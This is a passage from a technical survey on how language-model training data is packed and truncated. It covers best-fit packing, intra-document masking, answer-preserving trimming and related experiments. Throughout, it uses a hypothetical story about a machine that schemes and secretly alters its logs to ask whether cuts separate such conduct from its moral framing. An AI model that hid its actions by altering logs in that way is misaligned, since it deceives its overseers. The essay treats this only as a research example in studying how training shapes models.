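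Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) later found a larger gap in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, where they trained tiny models on 64-token excerpts from simple children's stories. The loss was 2.53 nats with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. The two gaps aren't directly comparable, partly because Rofin and colleagues blocked more of the gradient than Wu and colleagues, who let later losses adjust the weights that prepare earlier hidden states for attention.

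Rofin and colleagues also examined which information depended on pre-caching. The models learned parts of speech and simple syntax about as well without it as with it. Pre-caching did help them represent a broader property, how far into the original story a token came. A representation of where a plot is heading might be more like that property than like grammar, but the experiment did not test moral outcomes.

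A third influence, which Rofin and colleagues call circuit sharing, makes the loss of an ending less serious. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a skill it learns at one position is available at all of them. If predicting one story's ending teaches the model to recognise concealment, it can use that skill on a scheming scene in another story that has lost its ending. The cut removes one connection between a passage and its outcome, but the model can still learn about such passages from intact documents.

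### How far ahead the influence reaches

The experiments on myopic training used sequences of 64 tokens, while an ending may come thousands of tokens after the wrongdoing. Studies of trained models offer some indirect evidence about longer distances, because a model that prepares for distant text should contain some information about that text.

Most of these studies find that models plan only a short distance ahead. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A model that planned to write "accountant" represented that word in advance and chose "an" over "a" before it. Larger models were better at this. Models also often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but even the larger ones seldom planned far ahead. *ParaScopes* (2025) reports that hidden states at a paragraph break contain about as much information about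 the next paragraph as looking 5 to 10 tokens ahead would give. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), predictions decoded from hidden states generally became less accurate over the next eight tokens, and longer foresight appeared only in tasks with a regular structure.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) suggests that how far ahead a model's hidden states are informative depends on the training data. They were informative about steps further ahead when models had to find a path through a graph than when they generated strings from a formal grammar. Stories may have features of both tasks, since preparing for the ending helps a reader of a detective novel with a planted clue but not a reader of a loose series of episodes.

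Foresight also does not prove that later losses shaped the hidden states. Rofin and colleagues tested this in Google's Gemma 2 by comparing the features that helped predict up to five tokens ahead with those that mainly affected later predictions. The two sets overlapped less than pre-caching would suggest, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. A model might therefore learn that a scene is sinister because this helps it predict the next line, whether or not the ending is in the same sequence.

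The design of a model can further limit how much an ending affects the representation of the passage before it, because gradients travel back along the same attention connections that carry information forward. In Beam, where most attention layers reach back only 512 tokens, few direct connections link a deed to a punishment 3,000 tokens later. On present evidence, a missing ending probably has little effect on how the model represents the passage, compared with the lost training in predicting the ending. This inference rests on short sequences and mostly small models. Pre-caching grew with model size in the tests by Wu and colleagues, so larger models could behave differently.

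### Fragments that contain only the moral

After a cut, the last 900 tokens of the scheming-machine story may start a sequence without the scheming that preceded them. The model then predicts the first words of the ending with almost no context, and the rest from the ending's earlier words.

When only the ending survives a cut, how much it teaches the model about wrongdoing depends on how much of the earlier events it repeats. If an operator explains that the machine altered its logs for months and then describes how she found out, the fragment still links concealment to discovery. The repeated information plays the same role as the later symbols in the simplified process. If the fragment contains only a maxim, such as "pride comes before a fall", the model learns the wording of the judgement but not which conduct it condemns. Fables that end in a one-line moral would lose the most from such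 a cut, but most are so short that a cut rarely falls inside them.

### Fragments beside unrelated documents

Without intra-document masking, the moral also becomes context for the plumbing advice after it. Other packing methods, such as best-fit packing, can produce the reverse order by placing the last piece of a long document after an unrelated document in the same sequence. A scheming scene might then follow a cooking page and an end-of-document marker, as if it opened a new document.

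If developers place documents together at random, the neighbour u carries no information about the fragment's true framing, so P(f | s, u) = P(f | s). The best prediction therefore does not depend on the cookery page, and the effects of accidental pairings should cancel out over many sequences. The attention measurements of Zhao and colleagues suggest that real models learn this imperfectly. With a window of 8,192 tokens, masking lowered their models' perplexity on books from 11.34 to 10.70. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so the difference is about 0.06 nats per token. Zhao and colleagues did not measure fragments separately, so this difference reflects the effect of neighbouring documents in general.

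Larger models may be less affected. According to Freeburg, Llama 3's developers found that masking other documents had limited impact in standard pretraining but was important in continued pretraining on very long sequences. DeepSeek-V3's developers did not use this masking, and the training scripts for Olmo 3 turn it on only in the long-context stage.

If developers deliberately pack similar documents together, the pairings are no longer accidental. A search for related text might place an essay that admires machine cunning before a fragment of the cautionary tale. Without masking, the model could use the essay to predict how the tale continues, and could learn to treat one author's approval as the framing for another author's villain.

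## Which packing methods keep documents whole, and what do they cost?

Developers can keep every document that fits in the context window whole with almost no extra computation. Best-fit packing does this by choosing which documents share a sequence, instead of joining them in random order and cutting wherever the window ends. Documents longer than the window can't fit in one sequence, so developers split them, trim them, discard them or lengthen the window.

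### Best-fit packing step by step

Ding and colleagues treat packing as a bin packing problem, in which items of different sizes must fit into as few fixed-size containers as possible. The items are documents and the containers are training sequences of L tokens. No known method quickly finds the best arrangement for every large collection, so best-fit packing approximates it.

1. Cut each document longer than L into pieces of L tokens, with a shorter piece at the end if some text is left over. Leave every other document as a single piece.
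2. Sort the pieces from longest to shortest.
3. Put the next piece in the sequence with the least free space that can still hold it. If no sequence has room, start a new one.
4. When no pieces remain, fill the gaps with padding.

The steps below apply the algorithm to the five documents from the earlier example, which are 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3 tokens long, with a window of 8 tokens.

| Piece | Where it goes | Space left in that sequence |
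|---|---|---|
| First 8 tokens of A | new sequence 1 | 0 |
| All 7 tokens of B | new sequence 2 | 1 |
| Last 6 tokens of A | new sequence 3 | 2 |
| All 5 tokens of C | new sequence 4 | 3 |
| All 3 tokens of E | sequence 4 | 0 |
| All 2 tokens of D | sequence 3 | 0 |

The algorithm places long pieces first because they are the hardest to fit, and it can then use the short ones to fill the gaps.

The scheming-machine story still has to be cut once to fit a window of 8,192 tokens. The first piece holds the preface and the first 7,892 tokens of scheming, and the second holds the last 908 tokens of scheming and the ending, so no sequence contains scheming without one or the other. About 90 per cent of the scheming shares a sequence with the preface and only 10 per cent with the ending, compared with an average of 47 per cent for each under concatenate-then-split.

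The story's ending keeps little of its earlier context because the story's second piece happens to be short. Over many long documents, the last piece averages about half a window under either method. Best-fit packing lengthens only the first piece, so it helps prefaces more than endings. A developer who cared more about endings could cut each document starting from its end, so that the short piece came first.

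### How the search stays fast

A naive program would compare each piece with every open sequence, and a web corpus can have hundreds of millions of them. Ding and colleagues avoid this by tracking only which amounts of free space are available, since sequences with the same amount are interchangeable. There are at most L such amounts, however large the corpus is.

The packing program tracks the free space in each sequence with a binary tree that has L leaves, where L is the sequence length in tokens. Leaf i has the value i if some sequence has exactly i free tokens, and 0 if none does. The last leaf has the value L, which represents an empty sequence. Every node above the leaves takes the larger of the two values below it. To place a piece of w tokens, the program starts at the top and goes left if the left-hand value is at least w, and right otherwise. It ends at the smallest free space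 that fits, looks up a sequence with that much room, and updates the tree.

In the example, when the program comes to document E, which needs 3 tokens, the available spaces are 1, 2, 3 and 8. The largest space in the left half of the tree is 3, so the program goes left. The largest space in the left part of that half is 2, which is too small, so the program goes right and reaches the leaf for 3. The search takes three steps with a window of 8, and only 13 with a window of 8,192.

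Packing N pieces takes time proportional to N log L. Sorting them takes time proportional to N, because every length is a whole number between 1 and L and the program can count how many pieces have each length. On a single processor thread, Ding and colleagues packed a billion documents into 2,048-token sequences in 10,816 seconds, or about three hours, and two billion in just over six hours. First-fit packing, a standard alternative that puts each piece in the first sequence with room, took more than seven hours for a billion documents. It is slower because it has to keep track of the order of the sequences.

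### How much padding it needs

Best-fit packing sometimes leaves space in a sequence that is too small for any remaining piece, so it needs more sequences than concatenate-then-split. Ding and colleagues counted the extra sequences for RefinedWeb and The Stack, a collection of computer code.

| Corpus | Window | Sequences under concatenate-then-split | Extra sequences with best-fit packing |
|---|---|---|---|
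| RefinedWeb | 2,048 | 260 million | 6,253 (0.0024%) |
| RefinedWeb | 8,192 | 65 million | 411 (0.00063%) |
| The Stack | 2,048 | 64 million | 1,786 (0.0028%) |

These figures are far better than the theoretical guarantee, which is that a large collection needs at most about 22 per cent more sequences than the best possible arrangement. Web corpora contain so many short documents that the algorithm can nearly always find one to fill a gap. Collections with fewer short documents would pack less well. If every document were 5,000 tokens long and the window were 8,192, no two would fit together and padding would take up 39 per cent of each sequence. A developer with short stories of that length would need to pack them with shorter material.

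The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* compares best-fit packing with two simpler methods that require only small changes to a standard data loader. The model's developers wanted to train it on trajectories, which record the steps an AI agent takes as it uses software tools to complete a task. A trajectory defines the tools at its beginning, so a fragment from the middle shows the agent calling tools that the fragment doesn't define.

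One of the two simpler methods restarts a cut-off document at the beginning of the next sequence. This needs no padding, but the model trains more often on the beginnings of documents than on the rest. If a cautionary tale short enough to fit in the window is cut off, the model trains on one copy that stops before the moral and one complete copy. The other method replaces the incomplete copy with padding.

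| Method | Documents cut | Padding | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenate-then-split | 30.2% | none | 73 billion |
| Restart the cut document | 17.8% | none | 73 billion |
| Pad instead of cutting | 0.0% | 17.55% | 89 billion |
| Best-fit packing | 0.0% | 0.01% | 73 billion |

Padding keeps documents whole too, but it requires processing 22 per cent more tokens for the same amount of text. Restarting adds no tokens, but it keeps prefaces while dropping many endings. Best-fit packing avoids both the extra tokens and the lost endings for documents that fit in the context window.

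### Documents longer than the window

Best-fit packing has to cut any document longer than the context length L, and developers differ over where to make the cuts. The Qwen team considered three options and chose, for its main training, to split the document into consecutive window-length pieces, as Ding and colleagues do. However, discarding oversized documents did slightly better in the team's pilot study.

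A sliding window is a compromise in which the pieces overlap and the last one can extend backwards until it fills a sequence. In the scheming-machine story, the first piece would still hold tokens 1 to 8,192, but the second would run from token 1,809 to the end. About 90 per cent of the scheming would then appear in the first sequence with the preface, and 83 per cent in the second with the ending. The model would also train twice on the 6,384 tokens that overlap. Overlap helps little with the middle of a novel, because the opening and the ending are still many windows away.

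Where the cut falls within a passage also matters. For the Slovene model GaMS3-12B, *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* describes dividing oversized documents at the ends of sentences, paragraphs or sections, depending on the corpus. A program then joins consecutive units into pieces that fit the context window, packs the pieces together and pads the remainder. This prevents a cut from splitting a narrator's comment in half. Cutting between paragraphs also often keeps the comment with the act it judges, though it can't keep a book's preface in the same piece as a much later chapter.

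### Split-shuffle packing

Split-shuffle packing, which Reflection used to pretrain Beam, addresses different problems. Under ordinary concatenate-then-split, consecutive pieces of a long document can fill several neighbouring batches, the groups of sequences that a model processes before each weight update. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, this causes periodic dips in the loss and spikes in the gradient. Because the cutting points are fixed, the model also trains on the same windows each time it repeats a document. Reflection therefore cuts long documents at points that change on every pass and scatters the pieces throughout the data.

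The method makes training smoother, but it does not keep short documents whole. After shuffling, Reflection joins most of the material end to end and cuts it every 16,384 tokens, so a fable that falls across a cut can be separated from its moral.

Changing the cuts between passes can help with long documents. Standard best-fit packing measures its cuts from the first word of a document, so a passage separated from its framing on one pass is separated on every pass. If the passage and its framing are less than a window apart, new cuts may put them in the same sequence.

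This is one reason to see random truncation as data augmentation, which means creating varied versions of the same training example. But augmentation is meant for cases where every version should teach the same thing. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after cropping, but a cautionary tale may no longer work as one if truncation removes the warning.

*Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) shows that slicing long documents can also create duplicates. Some of the training documents for Mellum 2, a coding model from JetBrains, were so repetitive that cutting them into pieces of 8,192 tokens produced exact copies. The developers had sorted the data in a way that put the copies at the same position in each of 16 equal shards, and the loss dipped 16 times in every phase of pretraining. They left the duplicates in place after finding no measurable effect on training.

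### Discarding what does not fit

For Beam's midtraining, Reflection switched to a method it calls filter-best-fit, which never cuts a document. The method first removes every document longer than the window, then packs the rest into a small group of sequences at a time. Each document goes into the sequence where it leaves the least space. When a document doesn't fit in any of them, the program pads and releases the whole group and starts a new one.

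Suppose a group has two sequences of 8 tokens, and documents of 5, 6, 2 and 4 tokens arrive in that order. The first two go into separate sequences, and the 2-token document fills the gap beside the 6-token one. The last document has 4 tokens but only 3 positions remain, so the program releases the group with 3 of its 16 positions empty. The original algorithm leaves fewer positions empty because it can search the whole corpus for a document of 3 tokens.

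According to the report, padding can be "non-trivial", partly because the software that computes attention requires documents of certain lengths. To save computation, Reflection changed its training software so that padding tokens skip the model's expert layers, the specialised parts of the network that each process only some of the tokens.

Filtering out documents that exceed the context window guarantees that packing never separates scheming from its preface or ending, but it removes long books. The median book in Dolma would not fit in the 32K window of Beam's first midtraining stage, although even *Moby-Dick* would fit in the 512K window of the second. When Kojic and colleagues fine-tuned Mellum 2 on conversations and coding tasks, they similarly dropped examples that did not fit rather than truncating them.

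### Cutting the middle to keep the end

A reasoning trace records a model's intermediate work on a question, followed by its answer, so truncation can remove the answer much as it can remove the ending of a cautionary tale. In *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026) describe traces that often exceed 10,000 tokens, while the first stages of training used a 4K window. Plain truncation would keep only the start of these traces, so the model would train on reasoning that never reached a conclusion.

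The company behind the model, Zyphra, instead used what it calls answer-preserving trimming.

1. If the whole conversation fits in the window, keep it unchanged.
2. If it does not, remove text from the end of the last block of reasoning, just before the final answer, until it fits.
3. If a conversation with several turns is still too long, delete the reasoning from earlier turns but keep their answers, then repeat the second step.
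4. If the answers alone are too long, discard the example.

Washbourne and colleagues kept the start of the reasoning because it usually contains the plan, while the later part works out details. They re-trimmed the original traces at each stage to fit windows of 4K, 32K and 131K, so the model trained on more complete versions as the window grew. Trimming creates an artificial jump from unfinished reasoning to a finished answer, but they noticed no obvious artefacts in the trained model.

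The same procedure could preserve the beginning and end of a story. With an 8,192-token window, it would keep the scheming-machine story's preface, the first 6,992 tokens of scheming, and the ending, and remove the 1,808 tokens just before the ending. With a 4,096-token window, it would keep the first 2,896 tokens of scheming. The model would always train on a scheme that someone had warned about and that failed, although the text might skip the events that led to the scheme being discovered.

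This would be harder to automate for fiction, because the moral judgements in a novel have no boundary markers like the special ones that separate the reasoning from the answer. The method also removes too much from long works. To fit *Moby-Dick* into 8,192 tokens, a developer would have to discard 97 per cent of it, and the last chapter might not judge any of the acts in the part that remained.

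### Grouping related documents

Packing can also determine which documents share a sequence. If developers group related documents and treat each group as a single document, the model can use one to predict another. Most examples involve code, where a file often depends on definitions in other files from the same project. About 600 billion tokens of the Qwen team's midtraining data consisted of files from the same code repository, joined with special tokens between them. For the long-context stage of Mellum 2, Kojic and colleagues placed related files before the file the model had to complete.

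GaMS3-12B's developers paired English and Slovene versions of the same text in the first stage of the model's training. In some corpora they alternated paragraphs in the two languages, and in others they put the two complete documents one after the other.

A developer could group stories with the texts that judge them. A hostile review could go before a story as a preface or after it as an ending. Grouping could also rejoin the chapters of a serial novel. The developer would have to find and order the related texts, which would leave less room for the story. A 3,000-token review in an 8,192-token window leaves only 5,192 tokens. Any intra-document masking would also have to treat the group as one document.

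### Putting the ending first

Some training methods reorder the text within a document. Fill-in-the-middle training teaches a model to complete a gap, such as a missing line in a program. The developer cuts a document at two random points, moves the middle section to the end, and marks the parts with special tokens. The model then predicts the middle after processing the beginning and the end.

This lets the model use the outcome of a short cautionary tale when predicting the wrongdoing, which ordinary left-to-right training never allows. Kojic and colleagues applied the method to half of all documents in the first phase of pretraining Mellum 2, which covered about 6.2 trillion tokens, mostly web text. Two random cuts leave an average of a third of a document in the middle, so in that phase the model predicted at least a sixth of the text in a typical document with the ending already in view,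 provided the document fitted in the window. Special tokens mark the gap-filling task, so what the model learns from it may not carry over to ordinary writing. In the last phase, the developers restricted the method to source code.

*A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* describes a related technique, Untie the Knots, which the developers of dots.llm1 used to extend the model's context window. It splits documents into chunks, shuffles them and trains the model to reconstruct the original text, in order to teach it to use distant context without a large supply of long documents. The shuffling could put an ending before the scene that led to it.

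### Longer and variable windows

Only a window longer than the document keeps all of its text in order, from opening to ending. Developers can also vary sequence length within a single training stage by grouping documents by length and giving each group a suitable window, while keeping the number of tokens in a batch constant. A batch of about a million tokens could contain 512 sequences of 2,048 tokens, 128 of 8,192 or 16 of 65,536. Short pages then need little padding, and long documents are less likely to be cut. But length is related to subject. A batch of 65,536-token sequences might contain only books and reports, so developers have to mix the batches carefully.

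Most developers lengthen the context window in stages, but they do not always use the longest one for books. In the 32K stage of ZAYA1-8B, reasoning traces made up 86.1 per cent of the data and naturally long documents 0.8 per cent. In the 131K stage, the figures were 75.0 and 6.4 per cent. The developers of GaMS3-12B had 12.8 billion tokens from Slovenia's national library, including old newspapers, journals and books. They trained on this material with a 65K window and left it out of the final 131K stage.

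### What each method preserves

The table shows what each method does to a document that fits in the window and to a book several windows long. "Unless masked" means that intra-document masking would hide the unrelated text.

| Method | Does a short document stay whole? | Does the middle of a book share a sequence with its opening or ending? | Is unrelated text visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One document per sequence, with padding | Yes | No | No |
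| Concatenate-then-split | Not always | No | Yes, unless masked |
| Split-shuffle packing | Not always | No | Yes, unless masked (Beam masks it) |
| Restarting cut documents | Yes, but with an extra, incomplete copy | No | Yes, unless masked |
| Best-fit packing | Yes | No | Yes, unless masked |
| Filter-best-fit | Yes | No, because the method discards the book | Yes, unless masked (Beam masks it) |
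| Trimming that keeps the ending | Yes | The trimmed version keeps both, but most of the middle is gone | Depends on how developers pack the result |
| Grouping related documents | Depends on the packing method | No, though a related text may supply other framing | Related text is visible by design |
| A window longer than the book | Yes, if combined with best-fit packing | Yes, both | Yes, unless masked |

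Masking changes only the last column, since it can't restore framing from another sequence. Packing can't keep a passage with its moral framing either when the two are more than L tokens apart. Developers then have to shorten or reorder the text, lengthen the window, or add framing from somewhere else.

The simplest way to add framing would be to copy it into every fragment. Freeburg counts 35 fragments when *Moby-Dick* is split every 8,192 tokens. If the book had a 300-token preface, repeating it in the 34 fragments after the first would add 10,200 tokens, or 3.6 per cent of the book's length. Training repeatedly on the same text can teach a model to reproduce it, but developers could leave the copies visible to the model and exclude them from the training objective. The Qwen team already masks highly repetitive segments, such as standard headers in code files, for a similar reason.

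### What developers use

Several developers have described their packing methods in technical reports. Many of them change method between stages.

| Model | Stage and window | Packing method | Documents longer than the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | Pretraining, 16,384 | Split-shuffle packing | Cut at random points |
| Beam | Midtraining, 32K and 512K | Filter-best-fit | Discarded |
| Olmo 3 | Pretraining and midtraining, 8,192 | Concatenate-then-split | Cut wherever the window ends |
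| Olmo 3 | Long-context stage, 65,536 | Best-fit packing | Cut into pieces |
| Mellum 2 | Pretraining, 8,192 | Best-fit packing | Cut into pieces |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Midtraining, 262,144 | Best-fit packing | Cut into pieces |
| ZAYA1-8B | Fine-tuning, 131K | Best-fit packing | Prepared separately for each dataset |
| GaMS3-12B | Continued pretraining, 65K and 131K | Heuristic packing with padding | Cut at the end of a sentence, paragraph or section |

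Beam and *Olmo 3* both allowed short documents to be cut during pretraining, when the models processed most of their tokens, and used a form of best-fit packing only later. The reason may be that the damage is easier to notice in later stages. A coding task without its tool definitions or a proof without its answer is obviously broken, whereas a web page without its first paragraph is still mostly usable. Washbourne and colleagues had seen models hallucinate after training on the endings of examples cut at a fixed boundary. Computing time can't be the main reason, because packing a billion documents takes a few hours on one processor thread, and Mellum 2 showed that the method is practical for a full pretraining run of about 10.6 trillion tokens.

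Developers choose whether to mask other documents separately from how they pack them. Reflection masks other documents throughout Beam's pretraining and midtraining, and restarts the position numbering at each document boundary. Kojic and colleagues credit best-fit packing with reducing errors caused by unrelated documents in the same sequence, but without masking, the model can still see those documents. Best-fit packing removes fragments that have lost their beginnings, which a model might otherwise interpret using whatever text comes before them.

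## What have experiments on packing found?

Best-fit packing adds almost no overhead, so the case for it depends on whether keeping documents whole produces a better model. Researchers test this by training models on the same text arranged in different ways. The main finding so far is that models trained on fewer document fragments make better use of the text in their context, especially when it contradicts something they have memorised. All of these experiments measured capabilities, such as reading comprehension and programming, rather than values or conduct.

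### Training with fewer cuts

In the experiment that started this line of work, Ding and colleagues trained 13-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, using either concatenate-then-split or best-fit packing, with windows of 2,048 and 8,192 tokens. They also trained a pair of 7-billion-parameter models on 300 billion tokens of code. Across 22 tasks, best-fit packing never did significantly worse than concatenate-then-split.

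| Test | Window | Concatenate-then-split | Best-fit packing | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension, average | 2,048 | 46.7% | 48.9% | 4.7% |
| Reading comprehension, average | 8,192 | 47.1% | 49.0% | 4.0% |
| NQ-Swap | 2,048 | 45.62% | 51.03% | 11.9% |
| NQ-Swap | 8,192 | 47.07% | 50.04% | 6.3% |
| MemoTrap | 2,048 | 35.58% | 41.56% | 16.8% |
| MemoTrap | 8,192 | 37.61% | 40.28% | 7.1% |
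| Common sense and general knowledge, average | 2,048 | 64.4% | 64.8% | 0.7% |
| Common sense and general knowledge, average | 8,192 | 63.5% | 64.1% | 1.1% |

The relative gains can make the differences look larger than they are. The 16.8 per cent gain on MemoTrap is a rise of six percentage points, and the better model still failed 58 per cent of the items. The significance tests don't measure how much the scores would vary if the researchers repeated the training from a different random start. However, the results are mostly in the same direction at both window lengths and in code.

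Code allows the most reliable measurement, because software can check whether a program uses a name it never defined. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, 9.5 per cent of the programs written by the concatenate-then-split model had this error, compared with 4.0 per cent for the best-fit model. On another set, HumanEval, the rate fell from 5.1 to 2.4 per cent. The share of HumanEval programs that worked changed much less, rising from 17.5 to 18.3 per cent. Splitting a document can separate a definition from the code that uses it, and a model trained on many such fragments apparently learns to use names without defining them.

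Packing also affected how well the models followed a length instruction. Ding and colleagues asked models with a 2,048-token window to summarise news articles in three sentences. The concatenate-then-split model averaged 4.9 sentences and the best-fit model 3.1.

### When the context contradicts memory

NQ-Swap and MemoTrap matter most for moral framing because they test the model on contexts that conflict with what it has memorised. NQ-Swap gives the model a question and a passage in which a different name has replaced the real answer, and the model has to answer from the passage. MemoTrap instructs the model to depart from memorised text, for example by ending a familiar proverb with an unfamiliar word.

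Prefaces can require a similar use of context. A warning that a charming narrator is a villain can affect the model's predictions only if it outweighs the model's usual associations with charming narrators. Ding and colleagues argue that truncation weakens this use of context. When a cut removes the text on which a prediction depends, the model learns to rely on looser associations, and it may continue to do so when the context is present. If the same is true of moral framing, cuts in some documents could weaken the influence of prefaces in all documents. The experiment did not test this, since its passages and instructions had nothing to do with moral judgement.

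The best-fit models also used intra-document masking, while the concatenate-then-split models could attend to other documents in the sequence. To separate the effect of masking from that of the packing method, Ding and colleagues trained another model that used concatenate-then-split with masking, at a window of 2,048 tokens.

| Measure | Concatenate-then-split | Concatenate-then-split with masking | Best-fit packing with masking |
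|---|---|---|---|
| Context following (NQ-Swap and MemoTrap) | 40.6% | 42.4% | 46.3% |
| Inference between sentences | 49.3% | 50.4% | 52.3% |
| Reading comprehension | 46.7% | 47.9% | 48.9% |
| Common sense and general knowledge | 64.4% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 9.64 | 9.53 | 9.53 |

Keeping documents whole produced about two thirds of the gain in context following, and masking produced the rest. For reading comprehension, masking produced slightly more than half of the gain. There was no such comparison for code, so masking may explain some of the fall in undefined names.

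In the simplified process that Ding and colleagues analysed, a model trained on truncated strings always had a higher loss. Surprisingly, the two masked models had the same perplexity on real text to two decimal places, though they differed by almost four points in context following. One possible explanation is that nearby words are enough to predict most tokens, so a weakness in using earlier context barely changes the average. A developer who compared packing methods only by average loss would have missed the difference in context following.

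Best-fit packing improved context following by 5.7 points with a 2,048-token window and by 2.8 points with an 8,192-token window. The benefit should shrink as the window grows, because a longer window cuts fewer documents. But the gain in inference between sentences rose slightly, from 3.0 points to 3.4. Masking may have contributed more at the longer window, where a sequence held about 15 documents on average instead of four, but Ding and colleagues did not separate its effect from that of reduced truncation there.

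Truncation had little effect on general knowledge, probably because common facts appear in many documents, so a model can learn them from one document if they are cut from another. Rarer facts may be more vulnerable. At 2,048 tokens, best-fit packing raised the score on the harder half of ARC, a set of science questions, from 43.9 to 46.7 per cent, but made no significant difference to the easier half. Ding and colleagues found that the harder half contained more pairs of questions and answers that seldom appear together in text. At 8,192 tokens, the harder half improved by only 1.2 points, which was not significant. If moral judgements behave like facts, a model would still learn that fraud is wrong, because many documents repeat it, but could fail to learn a judgement that appears in only one story.

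### Removing unrelated neighbours

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the other documents in a sequence distract the model. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens, changing only which documents shared a sequence and whether the model could attend from one to another. They cut documents to fill the window in every arrangement, so the experiment did not test the effect of truncation.

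| Arrangement | Learning from examples in the prompt | Answering from memory | Answering from passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random documents | 63.5% / 62.4% | 10.3% / 8.0% | 30.3% / 29.6% |
| Documents from the same source | 65.0% / 66.0% | 11.1% / 7.9% | 30.9% / 30.0% |
| Similar documents | 70.9% / 69.5% | 11.3% / 8.2% | 32.4% / 32.7% |
| Intra-document masking | 70.5% / 71.2% | 11.6% / 11.0% | 32.5% / 33.2% |

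Each cell gives the average score at 2,048 tokens, then at 8,192. In the last column, the published average for similar documents at 8,192 tokens is 34.5 per cent, but the six scores used to calculate it average 32.7 per cent, so masking did better than grouping similar documents.

Masking improved answers from memory, which is odd because those questions come without a passage. But the prompts at 8,192 tokens also contained 48 worked examples about other facts, and models trained with unrelated documents in their context may have been worse at picking out the question they had to answer.

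Another test supports this explanation. Zhao and colleagues gave the 8,192-token models 30 documents, only one of which contained the answer. Grouping similar documents and masking both helped most when that document was near the beginning or in the middle of the prompt. A preface that contains a moral judgment also comes at the beginning, often far from the passage it applies to.

Grouping similar documents beat masking on HotpotQA, which requires the model to combine facts from several documents. Grouping scored 10.3 per cent and masking 8.3 per cent at 2,048 tokens, and the scores were 14.5 and 12.6 per cent at 8,192. A model that trains on related documents together may therefore learn to connect them. It would need to do so if a developer placed a hostile review beside the story it condemns. For most other tasks, Zhao and colleagues found that training on each document independently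 worked better, contrary to earlier research that favoured packing related documents together.

*KORMo* tested intra-document masking in a 1.33-billion-parameter model trained on 60 billion tokens of English web text. Masking raised the average of nine benchmark scores from 43.4 to 44.5 per cent, but the score on RACE, a reading test, rose only from 31.8 to 31.9 per cent. The masked models of Zhao and colleagues had gained about two points on each part of RACE with a 2,048-token window.

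KORMo's developers also tried combining intra-document masking with a limit that restricted attention to the previous 1,024 tokens. Adding the limit reduced the average to 43.6 per cent, which removed most of the benefit of masking. The drop may mean that models make some use of text more than 1,024 tokens back, where a preface would often be. But the differences are small and, without repeated runs, could be due to chance.

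### Tests by model developers

The appendix to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* describes a pilot study of packing methods for a coding model. The developers trained models with each method on the same amount of text, then asked them to repair bugs in real software. They measured how closely each proposed repair, or patch, resembled the correct one and how often the model produced no patch.

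| Method | Documents cut | Similarity to the correct patch | Empty patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenate-then-split | 30.2% | 16.7% | 38.9% |
| Restart the cut document | 17.8% | 17.2% | 35.8% |
| Pad instead of cutting | 0.0% | 16.9% | 34.4% |
| Best-fit packing | 0.0% | 17.8% | 36.3% |
| Best-fit packing, splitting oversized documents | 0.0% | 20.2% | 25.0% |
| Best-fit packing, overlapping the pieces | 0.0% | 20.2% | 25.1% |
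| Best-fit packing, dropping oversized documents | 0.0% | 20.8% | 24.3% |

The developers' figures only partly support their conclusion that removing fragments steadily improves performance. All the alternatives reduced empty patches, as expected if fragments do harm. But padding removed fragments as completely as best-fit packing and raised similarity by only 0.2 points over concatenate-then-split. The appendix gives no estimate of chance variation, so the one-point advantage of plain best-fit packing may not be reliable.

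The largest improvement came from how the developers handled documents longer than the window. Splitting them before packing reduced empty patches by 11 points compared with plain best-fit packing. The developers do not explain in the appendix how the plain version treated these documents, so the cause is unclear. Empty patches fell most, from 56.8 to 36.2 per cent, when the prompt contained the whole file with the bug. Dropping oversized documents did slightly better than splitting them, perhaps because it removed the remaining fragments or because very long files make poor training data. The developers also measured how closely patches resembled a correct one, which does not show whether they fixed the bug.

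The *Beam Model Technical Report* compares split-shuffle packing with a baseline in smaller models. Split-shuffle packing gave smoother gradients and a less variable loss, and used computation slightly more efficiently. The report gives no benchmark scores for this comparison. Split-shuffle packing still cuts documents, so the comparison tests how developers spread pieces of text through training, not whether keeping documents whole helps. The developers also say that keeping samples whole helped in midtraining, but they publish no figures for that claim.

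### Deleting a chapter heading

When Freeburg deleted chapter headings, the prose that followed became slightly harder for all five models to predict. In the same experiment, Freeburg also tested the markup by presenting each heading either with a Markdown marker such as "##" in front or as a plain line with the same words.

Changing the markup had no detectable effect on the loss or on how much the models benefited from more preceding text. A sixth model, from another developer, responded to deletion in the same way, but its loss was very slightly lower on prose after a plain heading than on prose after a Markdown one.

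For these models, whether the line was present mattered far more than how it was formatted. Llama 3's removal of Markdown symbols should therefore do little to weaken a heading as a cue, whereas C4's punctuation rule removes the heading itself.

The effect was also short-lived. Freeburg measured it across the whole of *Moby-Dick* with a model of 1.7 billion parameters.

| Distance after the deleted heading | Extra loss, in thousandths of a nat per byte |
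|---|---|
| First 16 tokens | 33.5 |
| Next 48 tokens | 8.5 |
| 65 to 256 tokens | 3.0 |
| 257 to 1,024 tokens | 0.9 |
| Beyond 1,024 tokens | none detectable |

A second book, an 1883 scientific work by Francis Galton, gave a similar curve that started about twice as high. If a preface's influence faded as quickly, the preface would help predict only about the first ninth of the scheming in the 10,000-token story about a machine.

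A moral warning may stay relevant for longer than a chapter heading, however. A heading mainly marks a new section, which the prose soon makes clear. A warning that the narrator is lying can matter on every later page, and the prose may never reveal the lying. The experiment also cannot show what a model would learn from training on text without headings, because Freeburg did not retrain any models.

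### Do the effects persist in large models?

According to Freeburg, Llama 3's developers found that masking mattered little except on very long sequences. That is hard to reconcile with the small-scale results of Zhao and colleagues, who found clear benefits at both 2,048 tokens and 8,192, the length Llama 3 used for most of its pretraining.

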